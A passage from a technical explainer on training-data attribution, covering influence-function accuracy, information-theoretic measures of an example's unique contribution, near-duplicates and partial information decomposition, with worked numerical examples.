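When training is smooth, the predictions are very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the losses on test examples with their predictions. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma test covered only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger dataset the model was first trained on. The predictions also became less accurate as the removed subsets grew towards 20% of the data. Since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, the tests check the scores collectively and don't confirm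 the score of any single example.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each measurement, and each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, this is faster than the two earlier methods in the comparison, which take 20 to 100 times as long as training. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test images, while theirs hardly increases.

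### When trajectory methods fail

MAGIC can fail on a long training run even when every step is correct. *MathaMAGICal* applied it to the full training of a language model with 86 million weights, which took 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step going backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run. The common 32-bit number format can only hold values up to about 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the text blocks got no finite score. Capping the gradient made every score finite, but for two seeds the scores had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with retraining, which is close to chance.

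Scores for short stretches of training agreed much better with retraining. On the larger model described earlier, the four stretches of 100 steps each had median correlations with retraining of 0.86 to 0.99. On the smaller model, one stretch of 400 steps had a correlation of −0.08.

Even the good scores measured a block's effect only in their own run. When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the original. The pattern by type of text did carry over. The model was learning arithmetic from web pages and four kinds of exercise, and two of these, worked examples and simple sums, were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

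Deng and colleagues found that some of the error comes from assuming the wrong optimiser. Most trajectory formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single step. For GPT-2, the AdamW formula raised the rank correlation with the true effect from 0.372 to 0.734 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a small image network, it raised the correlation from 0.526 to 0.791 at a low learning rate, but only from 0.015 to 0.090 at a rate a hundred times higher. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors build up over the remaining steps, so an example from early in training is harder to score than one from near the end.

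### Do influential examples contain what the model learned?

All these tests compare a score with the result of retraining. People who want credit, or want something removed, usually care about content, and hope the top-ranked examples contain the fact or style in question. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether they do in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that carried it. They trained one GPT-2-type language model on all the text and another on what remained. For the test questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

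The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical patterns were quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars", but not "there are all cars"), reflexive pronouns such as "himself", word order in questions that begin with words like "which", and words such as "anymore" that need a negative. In the two largest sizes, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to about chance for every pattern except quantifiers after "there". The researchers suspect their filter missed some sentences with that pattern.

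The study compared three ways of handling the curvature. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from the correlations among gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. To isolate the property, the study ranked training sentences by their score for the correct test sentence minus their score for the incorrect one. K-FAC did best on all four patterns. Up to 86% of its ten top-ranked sentences carried the property for the "there" pattern, 51% for both questions and negatives, and 30% for reflexives. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, where a single word identifies the pattern. It matched K-FAC on questions but did worse on negatives and the "there" pattern.

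The method did worse on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The test set held 7,731 facts, but the researchers used only those whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. That left 601 facts for a model trained on a general collection and 3,221 for one trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten sentences the method ranked highest for each fact, at most 35% contained both names in the general collection and at most 26% in Wikipedia. This is still far better than chance, since the method had to pick those sentences out of about five million.

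With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. In the grammatical tests, most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the full pattern contained part of it, such as a negative without the word that needs one.

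Removing the supporting sentences had surprisingly little effect on overall accuracy, which fell by 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%, in the general collection and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, in Wikipedia. But many more individual facts changed than these net figures suggest. The first model lost 52 of the roughly 113 facts it had known and, judging by the percentages, gained about 30 others. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of about 660 and gained nearly 160. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. For example, a model that no longer sees "Warsaw" described as a capital in its training data may be more likely to choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the study used one seed and shuffled the data separately for the two models.

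The second model still knew more than half of the facts, although the filter had removed the sentences that most obviously taught them. It may have guessed from how common each answer was, from related facts, or from sentences the filter missed. If so, a top-ranked sentence that doesn't contain the fact isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may have learned the answer partly from it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a similar experiment on grammar by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern harmed accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

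### From influence to content

Influence scores describe the effect of a whole example, and that effect may come from an unexpected part of it. Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise one fish were pictures of dogs. The scores were easier to interpret for a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital. Koh and Liang had deliberately left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. But to confirm that age was the reason, they needed a further calculation, which differentiates with respect to the individual entries in a patient's record.

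A low score is equally hard to interpret. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents could have taught it each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. A relative of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Some of this drop is expected, because deleting one of 50 documents that state the same fact changes little. But many unrelated documents, which should matter even less, ranked higher than the right ones.

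Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 for the words that state it, so those words add almost nothing to the score, and averaging over the whole document shrinks their contribution further. They switched to the negative log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, a simple method found 100% of the correct documents in one difficult setting, up from 1%. The new loss also improved results in retraining tests on another dataset, by up to 4.9 times, so the original scores had been poor estimates of influence as well as poor guides to content.

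Even if the company knew the exact leave-one-out effect of the fog picture, z_1, on one generated image of the bridge in fog, it would not know what the model had taken from the picture. A large effect would mean that the generated image depended on the picture, but the model might have taken the fog, the outline of the towers, or only the camera's bluish tint.

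## Unique information in the weights and in the predictions

A leave-one-out effect describes how an example changes one chosen measurement. Harutyunyan and colleagues define an example's unique information as everything the trained weights contain about it that a person could not have worked out from the other training examples.

### Filling the gap

Imagine an investigator who has the finished model and every photograph except z_1. The investigator knows that the company trained on one more photograph, but not which one. The best they can do is predict the weights by averaging over all the photographs that might have filled the gap:

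r(w | S_-i) = average over z′ of p(w | S_-i, z′),

where z′ is a possible replacement for z_i, and p(w | S_-i, z′) is the distribution of weights that training produces when z′ takes its place. The unique information of z_i is then

KL(p(w | S) ‖ r(w | S_-i)).

If every replacement produces about the same weights, the two distributions nearly coincide, and the weights contain almost no information about which photograph was used.

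Nobody can compute r for a real collection. The company would have to know how likely every possible photograph was, and train a model with each. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore put a simpler distribution, q, in place of r. If we write p for p(w | S) and average over the examples that might have filled the gap, then

average KL(p ‖ q) = average KL(p ‖ r) + KL(r ‖ q).

To see why, split log(p/q) into log(p/r) + log(r/q). The term log(r/q) is the same whichever example filled the gap, and averaging p over those examples gives r, so this term contributes KL(r ‖ q). A KL divergence is never negative, so the unique information is on average no larger than KL(p ‖ q), whatever q is. Choosing q = p(w | S_-i), the distribution that training produces with the gap left empty, gives the sample information:

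SI(z_i) = KL(p(w | S) ‖ p(w | S_-i)).

This shortcut introduces an error of KL(r ‖ q), the difference between filling the gap at random and leaving it empty. The error can be large. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a linear model on 80 points in two classes and found that one point had unique information of about 1.3 but sample information of about 3.0.

Their 2021 paper states the bound as if it held for every example, but the proof covers only the average, as Harutyunyan's later thesis, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), makes clear.

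### Adding noise to the weights

A worse problem in practice is that sample information is usually infinite. If the company fixes the seed, training on S gives one list of weights, w, and training on S_-i gives another, w_-i. The first distribution puts all its probability on w, where the second has none, so the logarithm of their ratio is infinite. A photograph that changes only the last decimal place of one weight gets the same infinite score as one that transforms the model. Varying the seed doesn't generally help, because a computer has only finitely many seeds, and the lists of weights they produce with the example will hardly ever match those they produce without it.

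Some researchers get round this by studying training methods that add continuous random noise at every step. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a definition for networks as developers really train them, so they add noise only once, after training. They replace w with w + ξ, where ξ is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Its covariance matrix, Σ, is a table that gives the size of the noise in each weight and how far the noise in different weights moves together. Bell curves always overlap, so the divergence is now finite:

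SI_Σ(z_i) = ½ (w − w_-i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w_-i).

For a single weight and noise with standard deviation σ, this is (w − w_-i)²/(2σ²), which is half the squared distance between the two models' weights, with distance measured in units of σ.

Suppose the model is one number, the mean of its training data, and the data are nine 5s and one 15. Removing the 15 moves the mean from 6 to 5. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the sample information of the 15 is 1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 2 nats. Halving the noise to 0.25 raises this information to 8 nats, although the data, the model and the effect of the 15 haven't changed.

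A figure such as 2 nats therefore depends both on the 15 and on how precisely someone chooses to read the model. Comparisons between examples are safer. Removing one of the 5s moves the mean by only 1/9, so its sample information is 1/81 that of the 15 at either noise level.

We can also calculate the true unique information here if we specify what else the tenth number could have been. Suppose it had a 90% chance of being another 5 and a 10% chance of being a 15. The unique information of the 15 is then about 1.1 nats with noise of 0.5, and 2.1 nats with noise of 0.25. It can never exceed 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10, because an investigator who is certain that the number was 15 has nothing more to learn about it. The sample information keeps growing as the noise shrinks, so it can give an upper bound of 8 nats, which is not much use when the true value cannot exceed 2.3.

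In the same example, the bound can fail for one number while holding on average. If the tenth number had been a 5, the mean would have been 5 with or without it, so its sample information would have been zero. But with noise of 0.5, its unique information would have been about 0.03 nats, because the investigator would still have had some evidence from the model against a 15.

### Choosing the noise

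In a model with many weights, the choice of noise can also change how the examples rank. Suppose removing photograph A shifts the first weight by 1, and removing photograph B shifts the second weight by 1. With noise of 0.5 in the first weight and 1 in the second, A scores 2 nats and B scores 0.5. If we swap the noise levels, B scores 2 nats and A scores 0.5.

Harutyunyan and colleagues offer two principled ways to choose Σ. One uses the jitter that training already has. Because each batch is a random selection, the weights never quite settle and keep moving around the minimum. Under simplifying assumptions, their positions follow a bell-shaped distribution whose covariance satisfies

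HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) Λ,

where H is the Hessian, η the learning rate, B the batch size and Λ the covariance of the individual examples' gradients. The jitter is larger when the steps are long, the batches small or the loss flat. In the simplest case, the resulting score matches one that the statistician R. Dennis Cook suggested in 1977 for finding important observations in a linear regression.

This choice makes the score depend on how the company trained the model. With the ten numbers, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of one, the mean jitters around 6 with a variance of about 0.45, and the 15 has a score of 1.1 nats. Batches of two halve the variance and double the score. The formula also assumes that removing an example leaves the jitter unchanged. That is far from true here, because the nine numbers left without the 15 are identical, so the jitter vanishes and the sample information is infinite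 again. Removing one photograph from a large collection would rarely have so large an effect, but the assumption is weakest for outliers, which are also the examples most likely to score high.

Jitter around one minimum is only part of the randomness in training, which also includes the choice of starting weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that their methods for comparing distributions of models over seeds could compute related measures of information. Those measures would account for both sources of randomness.

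### Information that the predictions never use

The other choice of Σ comes from asking about predictions instead of weights. Many changes to a network's weights make no difference to its output on the images it will actually meet. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, *functional sample information*, by adding the noise to the predictions:

F-SI_σ(z_i) = (1/2σ²) × average over x of ‖f_w(x) − f_{w_-i}(x)‖²,

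where f_w(x) is the prediction of the model with weights w for a new image x. When removing z_i changes the weights only a little, this is approximately

(1/2σ²) (w − w_-i)ᵀ F (w − w_-i), with F = average over x of ∇f_w(x) ∇f_w(x)ᵀ.

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how strongly the predictions depend on each weight. The formula matches the earlier one for the weights if Σ = σ²F⁻¹. This choice of Σ adds a lot of noise in directions that hardly affect the predictions, so changes in those directions barely count.

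Suppose a certain weight affects the model's predictions only when an image shows the face of the stranger at the railing in one tourist's photograph of the bridge. Training on the photograph changes the weight, and somebody who could inspect the weights might detect the change. But if none of the test images shows the stranger, the weight doesn't affect any test prediction, so the functional sample information does not reflect the change.

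The result would be different if somebody deliberately gave the model a picture of the stranger. An average over ordinary images can hide a dependence that one well-chosen query would reveal. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) therefore study single queries in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*. They measure the KL divergence between the predictions that models make for a query when trained with and without an example. To avoid retraining, they treat the network as a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which the predictions for any set of images jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. This gives direct formulas for the mean and variance of each prediction. In one test, the formulas took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, while training the 4,500 networks needed for a direct measurement took 100 hours.

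In Ye and colleagues' experiments on images, the divergence was greatest when the query was the removed example itself, and further queries revealed almost nothing more. For ordinary trained networks, the divergence peaked at the removed image or a slightly altered copy of it. By searching for the query with the largest divergence, they could produce pictures that closely resembled the removed images. This required comparing models trained with and without the image, which an outsider couldn't normally do.

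It is harder to say whether enough queries could extract everything in the weights of an ordinary network. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, sets separate limits on what an attacker can learn from the weights and from the model's outputs. It leaves open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could learn as much from the outputs as from the weights.

### A shortcut through a simpler network

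Both of the formulas that Harutyunyan and colleagues propose need the weights or predictions of the model trained without z_i, which would normally mean retraining once per example. To avoid this, they replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights, w_0:

f_lin(x) = f_{w_0}(x) + ∇f_{w_0}(x)ᵀ (w − w_0).

This *linearised* network can still treat images in complicated ways, but its predictions change in simple proportion to its weights. With a squared-error loss, there is an exact formula for its predictions after training for any length of time t:

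f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^{−ηΘt}) (Y − f_0(X)).

Here X and Y are the training images and their labels, and Θ is a table that compares the gradients of every pair of training examples. The last bracket contains the errors on the training images before training begins. The bracket with the exponential gives the share of those errors that training has corrected by time t. The remaining factors, Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹, apply the corrections to the new image according to how similar its gradient is to the training images' gradients.

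Removing an example then means deleting its entries from the table and updating the inverse. Unlike influence functions, the method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it was about 30 times faster in these experiments. But the computation needed to score every example grows with the cube of the number of examples. For a million photographs, the table alone would have at least a trillion entries. Most of the experiments used 1,000 or 2,000 examples.

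To test the shortcut, Harutyunyan and colleagues retrained real networks without each example in turn and measured how far the weights and predictions moved. One task was to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, and the other to tell cats from dogs, each with 1,000 training images. Some networks started from random weights, and others were *pretrained*, meaning that they had already learned from a different collection. These are the correlations between the estimated and measured changes:

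| Network | Weights, linearised | Weights, influence functions | Predictions, linearised | Predictions, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, one hidden layer, from scratch (digits) | 0.987 | 0.935 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Small convolutional, from scratch (digits) | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| Small convolutional, pretrained (digits) | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained (cats and dogs) | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.877 | 0.530 |
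| ResNet-50, pretrained (cats and dogs) | 0.968 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.715 |

The approximation works when the weights end training close to their initial values, as they do in very wide networks and pretrained ones. The small convolutional network's weights had to move much further from their random initial values, and the approximation failed, with correlations of 0.193 for the weights and 0.033 for the predictions.

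As expected, a penalty for moving away from the starting weights often helped. But the small network's correlations stayed near zero even with the penalty, which also lowered the correlation for ResNet-50's predictions from 0.895 to 0.519. A company that trains an image generator from scratch should therefore be cautious about relying on these scores, while one that adapts an existing model with a small set of new pictures has more reason to use them.

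### Which examples scored high

Harutyunyan and colleagues used the shortcut to compute functional sample information for several image collections. Most examples scored low. The lowest-scoring images of digits and pets looked typical and easy to recognise, while the highest-scoring ones looked odd or difficult. Among photographs of diseased cassava plants, the high-scoring images were often close-ups of the diseased spots.

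Other experiments changed the data to see what would raise the scores:

- **Wrong labels.** When the researchers gave 10% of the images random labels, the mislabelled images scored much higher on average than the rest. The network has to learn something peculiar to such an image in order to fit its label.
- **Rare groups.** They trained a network to tell pets from deer, with 4,000 dogs but only 200 cats among the pets. The cats scored higher on average than the dogs, although the network never learned that there were two kinds of pet.
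- **Varied sources.** In a mixture of 500 handwritten digits and 500 photographed house numbers, the house numbers scored higher. They come in colour and vary more.
- **Deceptive images.** When the researchers slightly altered 10% of the cat and dog pictures so as to fool another network, the altered pictures scored higher than the others, even with their correct labels.

The pattern fits an intuition that *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a collection of a million black cats and a million white dogs. Removing one cat should hardly affect the model, because its class is easy to infer from the other examples.

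A model can still learn something from an example with a low score. When Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring digits from their training set, accuracy barely changed at first. Recomputing the scores after every 5% removed gave much better results than using the original scores throughout, because removing one example can make another more informative. But once they had removed more than 80%, the network did worse than if they had removed the same number of high-scoring digits. Only unusual, difficult and mislabelled digits were left, and with so few examples the network would have learned more from typical ones. *Integrated Influence* (2025) objects to leave-one-out comparisons in general on similar grounds, because removing one example leaves in place the information it shares with others.

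The scores depend on both the network and its random starting weights. Scores from two quite different pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, had a correlation of about 45%. The correlation was lower, about 36%, between two sets of scores from the same pretrained ResNet-18 with different random starting weights for its last layer. Changing the length of training affected the scores less.

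Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the scores capture something inherent in the example. That seems right for groups of examples. House numbers also had higher scores than handwritten digits on DenseNet-121, and scores from one network worked well for choosing which digits to remove before training another. The evidence is much weaker for a single photograph. A correlation of 36% means that one set of scores accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other, so most of the differences between photographs could change with a new random start.

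### Uncertainty at a query

A more recent proposal measures information by how much an example reduces the model's uncertainty. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, choose a query, x_*, such as a new image, and define the *information loss* from removing z_i as

IL(z_i; x_*) = H(f_* | S_-i) − H(f_* | S),

where f_* is the prediction for the query and H its entropy (here not the Hessian). A finished network gives a single prediction with no uncertainty, so they too have to add some. They linearise the network around its trained weights and treat it as a Gaussian process. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its variance, so the definition becomes

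IL(z_i; x_*) = ½ ln(v_-i / v),

where v is the variance of the prediction with z_i in the training set and v_-i the variance without it.

In this kind of model, the variance depends on the training images but not on their labels. To see the effect, suppose we treat the ten numbers as equally noisy measurements of a quantity we knew nothing about beforehand. The variance of our estimate is then proportional to 1/10, and removing any one number makes it proportional to 1/9. The information loss is ½ ln(10/9), or about 0.05 nats, whether we remove the 15 or one of the 5s. Sample information, unlike information loss, depends on how far the number is from the mean, because removing a number x_i moves the mean by (6 − x_i)/9.

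An ordinary photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" should score high on the measure of Harutyunyan and colleagues, because the network had to change its predictions to fit the wrong label. If the collection has plenty of similar cats, the same photograph should score low on the measure of Tailor and colleagues, because the prediction would be almost as certain without it. Correcting the label would change this second score only indirectly, by changing the trained weights around which Tailor and colleagues linearise the network. If the mislabelled cat also looked unlike any other in the collection, both measures could rank it high.

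Tailor and colleagues intend this, because they want to credit examples that resolve uncertainty. They cite earlier work in which outliers and mislabelled examples strongly influenced many predictions but explained them poorly. However, this property makes the measure unsuitable for the hospital with the wrong sepsis label, which wants to find and remove that label's effect.

The divergence that Ye and colleagues use contains both kinds of effect. If μ and v are the mean and variance of a prediction with the example, and μ_-i and v_-i those without it, then

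KL = ½ [(μ − μ_-i)²/v_-i + v/v_-i − 1 + ln(v_-i/v)].

The first term has the same form as smoothed sample information, with the model's own uncertainty as the noise, and it grows when a wrong label shifts the prediction. The logarithm, once halved, is the information loss. (The two teams build their Gaussian processes differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.)

A label-blind score can still find mislabelled images if they share something visible with the query, but a single mislabelled image with no such feature would be much harder to find. Tailor and colleagues put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels. The network learned to misclassify new images that carried the pattern. For each of 100 such images, the researchers looked for the 50 training images responsible. Information loss ranked all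 50 at the top, while a standard influence-function method put only 5.8% of them in its top 50. Comparing the network's internal features found 98.5%, so the task may have been easy for any method that detects visual similarity.

The method also requires choosing a noise level, because its Gaussian process needs a variance, σ², for the noise in the labels. Tailor and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ and kept whichever performed best. The choice affects whether the score measures *unique* information at all. Suppose the query is the view from the riverbank, and the only relevant training images are five identical shots of it. If the prediction starts with a variance of 1 and σ² is 0.01, removing one of the five loses 0.11 nats, compared with 2.3 nats if it had been the only shot. If σ² is 100, the losses are 0.0048 and 0.0050 nats, so the four other copies barely affect the score.

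## Duplicates, groups and shared information

Suppose a model answers questions by looking them up in its training documents, and only two documents, which are identical, give the year in which a bridge opened. Deleting one doesn't change the model's answer, because the model finds the year in the other, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Each also has no unique information, because someone who has all the other documents already knows the year. Deleting both leaves the model unable to answer, so the pair together does have unique information. Someone who tested the documents one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was the source of the model's answer.

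Adding up separate scores also fails in less extreme cases. Suppose a model is the mean of ten numbers, eight 5s and two 15s. Removing one 15 moves the mean from 7 to 6.11, and removing both moves it to 5. With noise of 0.5, each 15 has sample information (the upper bound on unique information from the previous section) of 1.58 nats, but the pair has 8 nats. The pair has more than twice as much because removing both numbers moves the mean 2.25 times as far as removing one, and the formula squares the distance.

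A group can also score less than its members. If we change one of the 15s to −5, the mean of the ten numbers is 5. Removing either the −5 or the other 15 moves the mean by 1.11, so each scores 2.47 nats. Removing both leaves the mean at 5, so the pair scores zero.

### Near-duplicates in trained models

Developers can easily find exact copies and delete the extras. Near-duplicates, which differ slightly, are harder to find and more common. An experiment by Meeus and colleagues with question-and-answer records shows how near-duplicates distort the usual measure of memorisation. The dataset contained 1,000 unique records, plus 100 questions that each appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one randomly chosen token of the answer replaced. The researchers trained each of 1,000 language models on a random half of these 1,500 records.

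The records with near-duplicates had only about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones, but the models reproduced them more closely. Meeus and colleagues gave the models the questions and compared their answers with the originals using BLEU, a score for overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.070 for unique records and 0.363 for records with near-duplicates, about five times as high. The scores for the repeated records varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.313, so the models probably reproduced some answers almost word for word and others hardly at all. Somebody who used self-influence to judge privacy risk would therefore wrongly conclude that the repeated records were safer.

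However, the near-duplicates were not perfect substitutes, since a further version still helped a model that had already seen one. The original's self-influence was about a third of a unique record's. If any one version had been enough to teach the answer, it would have been about a sixteenth, because the original would have mattered only when all four others were missing, which happens in about one in 16 random halves. This assumes that learning the answer lowered the loss by the same amount for both records.

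Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training record on the target. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because several records had similar effects. They used the same ratio to search for near-duplicates among 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, again with 1,000 models. Of the pictures with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, while another picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were visibly near-duplicates, and the five pictures with the next lowest ratios also had visible near-duplicates. Comparing the pictures directly would take much less computation, but it wouldn't show whether a model can learn the same thing from either one.

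### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a general way to describe what several sources have in common, called *partial information decomposition*. It starts with some sources, here A and B, and a target, T, that we want to know about. The sources might be two training documents and the target a fact, or the weights of the trained model. The information that A and B together provide about T has four parts:

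I(A,B;T) = R + U_A + U_B + Syn.

R is the *redundant* information, which either source provides alone. U_A and U_B are the *unique* information of each source. Syn is the *synergistic* information, which the sources provide only together.

If A and B are both copies of a coin toss T, the whole bit is redundant. If A is a copy of T and B is a blank page, the whole bit is unique to A. The standard example of synergy is *XOR*, short for "exclusive or". If A and B are tosses of two fair coins and T records whether they differ, seeing one toss leaves the odds for T at fifty-fifty, but seeing both reveals T.

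Synergy can occur in training data whenever a fact is spread over two documents. Suppose one document mentions that the bridge opened in the year the ferry sank, and another gives the year the ferry sank. A model that can combine them learns when the bridge opened, but not if either document is deleted. Leave-one-out therefore credits each document with the whole fact and counts it twice, whereas it would not count a fact stated in two identical documents at all.

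This affects the definition of unique information in the previous section. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the mutual information between the weights and an example, given all the others. In terms of the four parts,

I(A;T | B) = U_A + Syn,

so their "unique information" also includes whatever the example provides only in combination with the rest of the data. That may be what a person who wants a document deleted cares about, since deletion removes both parts. But it isn't information that the document contains by itself.

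### Measuring the unique part

Ordinary mutual information gives the total and the amount that each source provides:

I(A;T) = R + U_A, and I(B;T) = R + U_B.

With the equation for the total, there are three equations for four unknowns, as Gutknecht, Makkeh and Wibral (2023) point out in *From Babel to Boole*. Someone therefore has to define one of the parts, and the other three then follow from the equations. The number of parts grows quickly with more sources, because information can, for example, be redundant between one source and a combination of two others. Three sources have 18 parts, and the five shots of the riverbank would have 7,579, with 31 equations to determine them.

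Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. For each possible outcome of the target, they take the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, then average over the outcomes. This measure can count different information as redundant because it compares only amounts. Suppose the target is the results of two independent fair coin flips, T = (A, B). Each coin provides one bit about every outcome, so the measure gives one bit of redundancy, although A reveals only the first result and B only the second. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) uses this example as a test case in which all the information should be unique.

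Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, also argued that the measure didn't fully capture redundancy. They added a requirement, now known as the *identity axiom*, that if the target is just the two sources together, the information the sources share about it should equal their mutual information, which is zero for two independent coin flips.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started instead from what unique information is good for. Imagine two people who bet on T, one of whom sees only A and the other only B. A has unique information if there is some bet on which the first person can expect to do better. Whether such a bet exists depends on how A relates to T and how B relates to T, but not on how A and B relate to each other, because neither person sees both. The researchers therefore define

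U_A = min over Q of I_Q(A;T | B),

where Q runs over every joint distribution of A, B and T that keeps the relation between A and T, and the relation between B and T, as they really are. The conditional mutual information is the unique part plus the synergy. Taking the minimum over all these distributions is meant to strip out the synergy and leave only the unique part.

In the XOR example, each coin on its own is independent of T. One permitted Q makes all three variables independent, so the minimum is zero and the whole bit is synergistic, as it should be. When the target consists of two independent coins, T determines both A and B, so only one Q is permitted and each coin has one bit of unique information.

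The definition is hard to apply to training data. Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, note that the minimum is difficult to compute even for quantities with a limited number of values. Their method extends it to continuous quantities, but they consider only the case where A, B and T are each a single number. By contrast, a small photograph has thousands of numbers, and a large network has billions of weights.

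### Why the natural requirements conflict

Computation isn't the only obstacle. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that with three sources no decomposition of the kind Williams and Beer proposed can have only non-negative parts and also satisfy the identity axiom. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, extended the proof to any larger number of sources, with weaker premises. They also spelled out a premise that the original proof had left implicit. Their version needs four:

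1. The parts add up. The information that any set of sources provides is the sum of the parts that belong to it.
2. No part is negative.
3. Two independent sources share no information about a target that consists of just those two sources. (This is the identity axiom, restricted to independent sources.)
4. Relabelling the target's possible values doesn't change any part.

A and B are the results of two fair coin tosses, and C records whether they differ. The target is all three values, T = (A, B, C). Any two determine the third, so T contains only two bits. Each of A, B and C provides one bit about T.

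A and B are independent, so by premise 3 they share no information about the target (A, B). A and B determine C, so T = (A, B, C) is a relabelled version of (A, B). By premise 4, A and B therefore share no information about T either. The same argument applies to A and C, and to B and C. Since no part can be negative, every part that belongs to two of the three sources must be zero, so their three bits cannot overlap. By premise 1, T must then contain at least three bits, but it contains only two.

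Rauh and colleagues derived the contradiction slightly differently, ending with a part of at most −1 bit. Documents can be related in a similar way. One might give the length of a bridge's main span, another the length of its approaches, and a third the total.

The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues applies even to two sources. It replaces premise 3 with a *chain rule*, which holds for mutual information. Under this rule, the information that sources share about a two-component target equals what they share about the first component plus what they share about the second once the first is known.

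Let the sources be A and B again, and let the target consist of A and C. If we start with A, the sources share no information about it, since B is independent of A. Once we know A, source A provides no further information about C, so the sources share none about C either, and the total is zero. If we start with C, the sources again share nothing, because neither alone provides any information about C. But once we know C, each source determines A, because B and C together determine A. The sources now share one bit about A, so the total is one bit. The total therefore depends on the order in which we list the components, which violates premise 4.

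### Which requirement to give up

Matthias and colleagues think relabelling is the hardest premise to abandon. Switching a forecast from Fahrenheit to Celsius shouldn't make us more certain about tomorrow's weather. Researchers have given up each of the other premises.

Some reject the identity axiom. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) calls it intuitive for two sources but questions whether it should extend to more. Anyone who rejects the axiom can keep Williams and Beer's original measure, whose parts are never negative, but must then accept that two independent coins share one bit of information.

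Others allow negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Matthias and colleagues illustrate this with a measure based on what two observers both know. In the XOR example, suppose both coins land on 0, so that T is 0. One observer sees A and the other sees B. Both know that at least one coin shows 0, which leaves three equally likely results, and T is 0 in only one of them. This shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so the measure gives a redundancy of log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. This interpretation is coherent, but a negative value is awkward as a description of what two photographers jointly contributed.

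Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfies the identity axiom and has non-negative parts, but it doesn't satisfy the chain rule and works only for two sources. Matthias and colleagues accept that a clear meaning in terms of decisions may justify these limitations.

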